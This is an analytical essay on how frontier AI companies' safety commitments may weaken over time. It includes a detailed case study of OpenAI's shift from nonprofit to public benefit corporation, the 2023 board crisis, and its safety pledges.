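# Drift in AI developers' safety commitments after they reach the frontier

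## What drift is and why it matters to the case for a careful developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several of these companies justified entering the field by arguing that, because AI could do catastrophic harm, they should be among those building it rather than somebody less worried. Drift is a lasting fall in the priority such a developer gives to safety, compared with what it promised or did when it started. It matters because the justification depends on how the company will behave once AI is truly dangerous, which may be many years after people decide to found it, fund it or work for it.

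### The argument for entry

The case for a careful developer is that someone will build dangerous AI whether or not any one group abstains, and developers differ in how much care they take. A careful group therefore does good by joining the race, and more good the closer it gets to the frontier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

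Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has defended the "coming regardless" part at the greatest length. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the common picture in which every company would like to slow down but none dares go first. He thinks too many of the players don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He expected that if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies at once, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining players would quickly take up the investment and much of the talent.

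Karnofsky's thought experiment is about companies and their staff, so it supports "regardless" only in the sense of regardless of what one company or one circle of worried people does. Whether governments could stop the race is a separate question, and it is still disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal, resuming only if China seems determined to race whatever happens.

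Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on who builds it and how, so a careful enough company at the frontier could leave the world safer than if it did not exist. Much of this effect would come from other companies imitating it, which he calls a race to the top. In one of his examples, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

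Other supposed benefits don't depend on other developers imitating the careful one. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) held that large models differ in kind from small ones, so some safety research requires access to frontier models. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) suggested that a careful developer with a lead of several months could use its own AI systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what its makers intend, before anyone caught up.

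The defenders admit drawbacks. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best from the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In 2025, before taking a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed these effects in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He judged the company good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of it than he would like. Nearly everyone quoted so far on the favourable side worked for Anthropic, was about to, or had family there. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their estimates of the balance, though it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

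The plain version of the argument leaves out time. The downsides begin at once, as a new competitor draws in money and talent and pushes its rivals to hurry. Some benefits also come early and last, since a safety technique published in the second year stays published. But the largest benefits, such as holding back a dangerous model or using a hard-won lead to work on safety, come at the end if they come at all. Anyone who backs a careful developer today accepts the downsides now in return for later decisions, made by people the company may not have hired yet, under pressures nobody has felt yet. The argument therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the company will still be careful by then, or at least more careful than whoever would otherwise hold its place.

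Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic is managing both to compete and to put safety first, but that "this may not last". His *Playbook* had already described how it might end. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, he wrote, there is nearly always a case for moving fast and putting fundraising first, so as to stay relevant and do good later. Each such step can be correct if one accepts the argument. A careful group's reasons for entering are also reasons to keep up, and the argument doesn't specify when keeping up requires too much compromise.

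A developer that drifts remains a strong competitor, and it keeps a reputation for care that it no longer deserves. Carlsmith similarly worries that safety-minded people who join a company may lead the public to trust it too much. How much drift weakens the case for a careful developer depends on the yearly chance of drift and on how many years the developer must stay careful.

### Outside money and the forms that take it in

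The most obvious pressure is financial. A developer must pay for an enormous number of specialised chips, and for the people who use them, before a new model earns anything. Anthropic's founders found that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, about seven times as fast as Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years. If the price of computation halves every two years, the bill for the largest model still rises about sevenfold a year, and a donation that paid for one training run would cover a seventh of the next. Hardly any donor can keep that up, so the plan includes running a business. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. It also means that investors and customers control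 money the developer cannot do without.

A company's legal form determines what it can offer investors in return for their money. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must serve a stated purpose, and it may not distribute any surplus as profit. It can accept gifts and borrow, but it cannot sell shares, which is how companies usually raise money on this scale.

A capped-profit company, the form OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025, limits how much investors can earn and gives any returns above that cap to a nonprofit. With a cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $100 million. The better the company does, the more its investors stand to gain from removing the cap.

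A public benefit corporation (PBC) has ordinary shareholders and no such ceiling. Its directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce this balance, not the public the company is meant to benefit.

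### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The testing organisation METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for releasing models, and eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve include provisions for revising the policy.

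Most of them are built around if-then commitments. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary. His example is a model that could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where determined users reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even keep it.

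That last part is a pause commitment, a promise to stop when the required safeguards are not ready. Sixteen companies accepted a version of it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, they commit "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

Karnofsky counts it as a strength that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a promise, since it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears. But this also means that a company gets credit when it signs and doesn't have to do the hard part until a model reaches the threshold. Drift is most worth looking for at that point, because the company must then act on its promise, quite possibly with a rival a few weeks behind.

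### Promises, practice and control

Drift can appear in what a developer has written down, in what it does, or in who has the power to change either. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a hypothetical developer, Larch, has a framework that promises outside testers six weeks with every new model.

Suppose Larch's board changes its promise of "six weeks" of testing to "appropriate time". The next four models still get six weeks, with the same testers and the same directors in charge. No model is any less safe yet, but Larch can now cut the testing without having to announce that it has broken its promise.

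Or suppose the framework promised only "thorough testing" from the start, and that wording stays. Testing time shrinks from six weeks to nine days, and the safety team's share of the company's computing power falls from a tenth to a fiftieth. Larch still complies with the wording of its policy, and people outside the company may not notice the difference. This is a change of practice, meaning a change in staff, computing power, testing time or decisions about release.

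In a last variant, Larch needs money for its next training run and gives a group of investors the right to appoint three of its five directors. The policy, the testers and the testing time stay the same, but the power to change them next year passes to people with different motives.

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a policy line by line, and they can learn a good deal about who controls a company from its charter and share filings. Practice is the hardest to see and matters most, because what a company does to its models makes them safer or more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months before his call for legislation, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, partly to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators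 sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step. If such teams can publish what they find, they would provide evidence about practice, which is now the scarcest kind.

Even with good access, practice is hard to measure in a fast-growing company. If Larch starts with 20 safety researchers in a staff of 100 and later has 200 in a staff of 4,000, the team has grown tenfold but its share of the staff has fallen from 20% to 5%. The share is usually the better guide because drift concerns priority, but some safety work takes the same effort however large the company becomes.

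Changes in written promises can also suggest drift where there is none. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's comparison, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Because each company writes the framework it must obey, its lawyers probably have a reason to prefer loose wording even if nobody intends to do less, so a vaguer policy is weaker evidence of drift than it would have been when frameworks were voluntary.

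### Learning and mistaken first impressions

A developer may also drop a rule because it turned out to be bad for safety. This is learning, and we should expect a fair amount of it in so young a field. For instance, a model can seem to have a dangerous capability because it has memorised tasks similar to the test, a problem that Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper discusses. A company that replaces such a test with a slower and more expensive laboratory trial has departed from its policy but become more careful. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a promise may later look like a bad one to have made, and that anyone who trusts a company because of a single pledge or governance mechanism is heading for disappointment.

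The developer may also never have been as careful as it seemed. Its founders may have misled people, or supporters may have mistaken a description of current plans for a binding promise. A company also gives up little by offering to hold back its model when the model is weak and the company has no customers. Karnofsky admitted that he saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a developer's leaders.

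Learning is the only one of the three explanations that doesn't weaken the argument for entry. A mistaken first impression means that the developer's care was overrated from the start, and that error doesn't grow if dangerous AI takes longer to arrive. The risk of drift does grow with each year of waiting. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should therefore worry mainly about having misjudged the founders, while someone who expects them in fifteen has much more reason to worry about how the company will change.

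The best single clue to whether a developer has learned or drifted is what replaces the old rule. A developer that has learned something will normally adopt a measure that covers the same risk at least as well. If Larch replaces its six weeks of outside testing with "appropriate time" and the next models get nine days, learning is a poor explanation unless Larch can show that the shorter tests catch as much. Timing also helps. Learning follows a finding, such as a test result or an accident, which the company can usually publish. Drift is more likely when the rule is about to hold the company back, for example when a rival has just released a model or investors are waiting. But timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule's faults also tend to show up when it first has to be applied.

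A series of revisions is better evidence of why a developer is changing its rules than any single revision. People who write rules before they have much experience can be expected to make some too strict and others too lax, so a developer that is honestly learning will also tighten some rules, to its own disadvantage. If every revision over several years loosens something, experience is probably not the only cause.

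A company that seems to have drifted may never have been as careful as it first appeared. Checking this takes evidence from its founding years, including budgets, contracts and letters, and above all a record of any serious sacrifices it made for safety. Early sacrifices that later stopped suggest drift, while a company that never made any may not have been committed to safety in the first place. Early employees can help settle the question, although those who left in anger and those who stayed and hold shares both have reasons to slant their accounts.

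The hardest case to judge is a developer that drops a rule because of its rivals. It says that keeping the rule would only give the lead to people who care less about safety. This counts as a safety reason under the argument for entry, so the company can present the change as learning, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026. A critic will answer that the company promised to withstand exactly this competitive pressure. One way to judge between the two is to ask what the developer has learned about its rivals since it made the promise. The existence of careless rivals is not new information, because the argument for entry already assumed it.

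## OpenAI's legal form, from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since 2015. Both times, its leaders said it needed more money to keep companies that cared less about safety from overtaking it. Of the possible reasons for the changes, this is the hardest to judge. The legal form matters because it determines who can overrule the managers and who gets the money if the company succeeds.

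### The nonprofit of 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its directors had final authority over all decisions and a legal duty to serve all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents humanity because it cannot represent itself in court. California's attorney general also supervises charities that operate in that state.

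In its early years, OpenAI had no product to sell and relied on donations. In a post arguing for a new structure, OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies also gave it computing credits and discounts. By 2019, OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

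### The capped-profit company of 2019

In 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit company, which it controlled, to raise money from investors. The cap applied to employees as well as investors. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI abandons for-profit conversion, will remain under nonprofit control* (2025) reports a limit of 100 times the investment.

With a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, but the investor would keep all of a $400 million share. A cap this high costs investors nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily rich, and its founders thought AGI might make it that rich.

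The nonprofit's directors could overrule the company's managers on any matter. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, states that the company warned investors in writing that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. In November 2023, the board used its power over management to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it reinstated him after nearly all the staff backed him.

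Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had rights to the company's technology that did not include AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that investors would get no financial benefit from AGI. The directors could therefore have decided never to sell AGI if OpenAI had built it.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

By 2024 this arrangement was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The company raised $6.6 billion late that year, but the money would turn into debt unless it adopted a more conventional structure, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

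In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run its own business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would lose its control of the company and keep only the votes of a minority shareholder. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

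OpenAI complained that its existing form did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. But the 2019 form was meant to restrict the board in this way. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, former employees and other critics pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that these safeguards were important to the mission, and asked why they had become obstacles to it by 2024. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, worried that a rich nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

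### The retreat of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The company still planned to remove the profit caps.

Altman told employees that the capped form had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. Taken literally, this reason is odd, because a hundredfold return is less likely when several companies share the market, so a cap would seldom cost investors anything. A cap is a problem in a crowded field because investors can put their money into a rival that has none. OpenAI was more direct in its letter ten days later, which said that many potential investors had turned down its recent rounds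 because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

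These percentages determine who gets the money. The right to appoint directors comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. Gioino confuses the two by treating the 74% in other hands as control that the nonprofit gave away. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, make the opposite point that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board.

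The attorneys general of California and Delaware set nearly the same conditions for not opposing the deal. California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important condition is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. If holding back a model for three months on safety grounds would cost shareholders $2 billion, directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh that loss against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it.

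The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or issue new kinds of shares that vote on directors. OpenAI must also publish a yearly account of its progress towards the mission and meet the attorney general's staff regularly. OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum by itself, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over it.

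Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the company's filings, warns that investors could use this power against directors they think too devoted to the mission. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, investors would currently need the votes of about 90% of the other shares to remove a director.

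The Foundation can also surrender its Class N stock, and the California memorandum leaves this decision to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. That may be enough time to go to court, but it doesn't give the attorney general the power to veto the change. The phrase "safety and security" has no full public definition. The committee's powers rest partly on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment.

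### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Both judgments can be right because they use different baselines. The December plan was only a proposal, so measuring drift requires comparing the outcome with OpenAI's actual form from 2019 to 2025. On that comparison, the nonprofit lost a good deal.

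The nonprofit lost management-level control. Previously, its directors governed the whole business, and the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. Now the mission comes first only in matters of safety and security. On other matters, the PBC's directors must balance it against shareholders' interests, even though the Foundation appointed them. Not For Private Gain objects in particular that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. A company that tests its models carefully could still lobby to defeat a safety law, and its directors could count the money saved as a reason to do so.

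The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. It can still block a release for safety reasons, but it can no longer reserve AGI for itself on the grounds that humanity would be better off if nobody sold it. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI.

The financial exchange is harder to assess, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent caps. If the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get all value above that amount under the old form and 26% of the total value under the new one. This simplified calculation ignores the small capped stake that the nonprofit also held and any later dilution.

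| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share, capped form | Nonprofit's share, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two forms pay the nonprofit the same amount when the total is about 1.35 times the sum of the caps, whatever that sum is. Below this point the nonprofit does better under the new form, and above it much worse. It has given up most of the returns from an enormous success in exchange for a solid share of a moderate one. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) presents the early money as a gain, writing that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage if the Foundation spends the money well. But the cap existed for the world in which AGI concentrates wealth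 on an unprecedented scale, and in that world the public is worse off under the new form.

The Foundation received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant would bring, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost upside it restores. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to be the body that can say no.

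### Capital and control in OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's first argument for restructuring is the cost of computing. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computation as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In its letter to California, OpenAI said that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's own company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI argued that if it could not compete for money and staff, AGI would end up with companies that have no charitable mission. In May 2025 Altman wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use OpenAI's systems would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps, eventually, trillions.

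This is the argument for entry applied to a company's legal form. It is a strong argument for taking outside investment and a fairly good one for removing the cap, because investors were refusing to accept the cap.

The need for capital is a much weaker reason for the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. The attorneys general got OpenAI to keep that control, and OpenAI still raised the money. TBPN Digest reports that the May 2025 version of the plan cleared the way for a $30 billion investment by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. OpenAI's leaders had therefore proposed to give up a safeguard that did not prevent the company from raising very large sums. Whether investors would also have accepted the older, stronger form of control is uncertain, because OpenAI never tried to raise money on this scale with only the cap removed.

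OpenAI's second claim is that nothing essential changed, because the nonprofit controlled the business before and still does. Taylor went further, saying the company has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The claim about control is correct in the sense that whoever appoints a company's board normally controls the company, but it omits how much narrower the mission's priority has become.

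OpenAI's own proposals of 2019, 2024 and 2025 each gave investors more than they had before. Most of the protections in the final structure came from the attorneys general, who could have sued. If OpenAI had changed its structure only because of what it had learned, it would probably have proposed some restrictions too. It may have done so with the safety committee, whose powers date from 2024, before the deal.

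### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI without time for adequate precautions. A typical trigger, it said, might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

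A company that kept this promise would abandon its own attempt when success was worth most. But OpenAI decides whether the promise applies. It would have to judge that a rival was ahead, likely to succeed soon, and safety-conscious. An unwilling management could avoid the promise for years by disputing any one of these points. The details were also left to case-by-case agreements.

Delaware's announcement of October 2025 lists the Charter among the commitments it secured, and one of the state's lawyers called it a key concession. The California memorandum only obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain explains why these terms do not bind the company to the Charter. A corporation's certificate of incorporation fixes what its directors must do, and OpenAI Group's certificate contains the mission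 but not the Charter's promise to stop competing with a qualifying rival and assist it. If a rival met every condition and the PBC kept competing, the PBC would not have breached its certificate. An attorney general could at most argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected the mission by allowing this.

The new structure probably makes it easier to keep the promise voluntarily. Standing aside for a rival would destroy a great deal of shareholder value, and directors who had to balance shareholders' interests might hesitate to do it. But if they treat the decision as a safety matter, they may consider only the mission.

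In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles that omits the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. In the statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since the new statement doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website two months later.

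Still, the new language is weaker in the ways that matter, because it states an expectation rather than a commitment like the Charter's, and it specifies no trigger. It is broader in one respect, since it could lead OpenAI to pause while in the lead, which the old promise didn't cover. Altman also pledged to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the best-known one.

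### The word "safely" in the tax filings

American nonprofits must describe their mission every year in a public tax return, Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares the versions OpenAI filed. In its 2016 return, OpenAI said it aimed to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI technology. In 2018 it dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans. In 2021 it said it would build the technology itself, instead of helping the world build safe AI. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity".

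In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI cut all this to a single sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It removed the word "safely" and the statement about financial return. Altman signed the tax return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring.

The word "safely" had been in the filings for only two years, not in every earlier one as Gioino's article in *Fortune* says, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI in some form. Since 2018, the Charter had used almost the same words as the new, shorter sentence. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the same form that dropped the word, still includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity" further down, in a description of the year's activities. Taken alone, the deletion is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI cared less about safety.

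The change to the mission's wording may matter more for enforcement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who drew attention to the change, wrote that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. The attorneys general's main condition strengthens his point, because it lets the PBC's directors consider only the mission when they decide about safety, and the mission now refers to benefit instead. A director who sincerely believes that faster release benefits humanity can therefore approve a model's release without breaking the rule.

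### The first year

Musk sued OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in 2026. He lost in May because he had brought his claims too late. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken a legal obligation to its early donors. Such time limits make it harder to use the courts to restrain drift, because a gradual change may look harmless until the period for challenging its first steps has run out.

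Most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI said it did this to avoid "fragmented governance". But someone on both boards must serve the mission in one role and, on most matters, balance it against shareholders' interests in the other. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the PBC's board is meaningless, because they would be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

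The attorneys general required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only the nonprofit, and gave OpenAI a year to find one. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. Delaware had required only that there be two such directors. California's text refers to "one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on the board should give up their PBC seat. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published on its first anniversary, counted Christiano's appointment as meeting the requirement.

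The critics concluded that OpenAI's board arrangements had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the PBC's board as well, including two finance executives who had joined in July. The critics also listed business ties that came out during Musk's trial. About two months after the California deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a company that is an OpenAI partner. The California memorandum requires most PBC directors to be free of compromising interests, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

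These critics had opposed the restructuring from the beginning, and a list of conflicts doesn't prove that any director voted the wrong way on safety. No public record shows how the safety committee has reached its decisions. But the committee's resources are a fair concern. The Foundation's 2024 tax return lists one employee and $7.7 million spent on charitable programmes. It is hard to see how a few part-time directors could check the work of a company with thousands of staff unless the Foundation hires its own experts.

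EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's holding at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. This makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, since the new stake was two months old and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, at first on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has given no timetable.

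### The share listing

A stock-market listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell and bring in public shareholders with no particular attachment to the mission. OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a listing but keeps postponing it. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By September he was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions were not the cause of the delay.

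OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

New shares dilute the Foundation's stake slowly. Selling $20 billion of them at the target valuation would reduce a 26% stake to about 25.6%. If the Foundation sold its own shares at that price to fund its whole $25 billion charitable programme, its stake would fall by another two points. Its hold on the board would weaken noticeably only if it sold far more. If its stake fell to 10%, investors would need about 74% of the other shares to remove directors, compared with 90% today. Class N stock would still let the Foundation choose the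 replacements, so investors would have to keep removing its directors, up to a third of the board each year, until it appointed people they could accept.

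## OpenAI's leadership, safety teams and release rules

OpenAI kept the same legal form from 2019 until October 2025, but during those years it dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, replaced most of its board, dissolved the team meant to prepare for superintelligence, and rewrote its rules for releasing models.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Investors had no vote, so any four directors could remove the chief executive.

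On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

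Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Within a day or so, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

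Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the affair for the new board.

Stokel-Walker notes that the review found the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Toner gave a somewhat different account in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors can stop trusting a manager over what he tells them about safety without believing that any particular model is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't settle the question.

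### What the board's power was worth

Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft could offer the staff nearly everything they needed to carry on elsewhere, because it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI. If the employees had moved, they could have resumed much the same work within weeks or months.

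This put the directors in a bad position even if they cared only about safety. If they had held out, they would have kept control of a nearly empty company while the research continued at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing it. A legal right to block decisions gives a board little control when the staff and chips can move to a company where nobody has that right.

Employees had financial reasons to want Altman back, as well as loyalty. His dismissal endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board also made itself easy to oppose by never giving staff a concrete reason for firing him. The episode is therefore a poor test of what would happen if directors stopped a model on safety grounds and published their evidence. Some employees who signed the letter might well have supported that decision.

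Delaying one model is also much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive. The nonprofit's safety committee can now order such a delay, and few people would resign over a three-month wait. An indefinite halt would be harder, because researchers who wanted to continue could move to any of several well-funded rivals, and the directors would remember that three of the four who voted against Altman lost their board seats.

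### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

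The words "to date" made the pledge a fixed amount of computing power rather than a fixed share. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, its pledge to the team came to 20. If it had 1,000 units two years later, it could have kept the pledge in full by giving the team 2% of the total.

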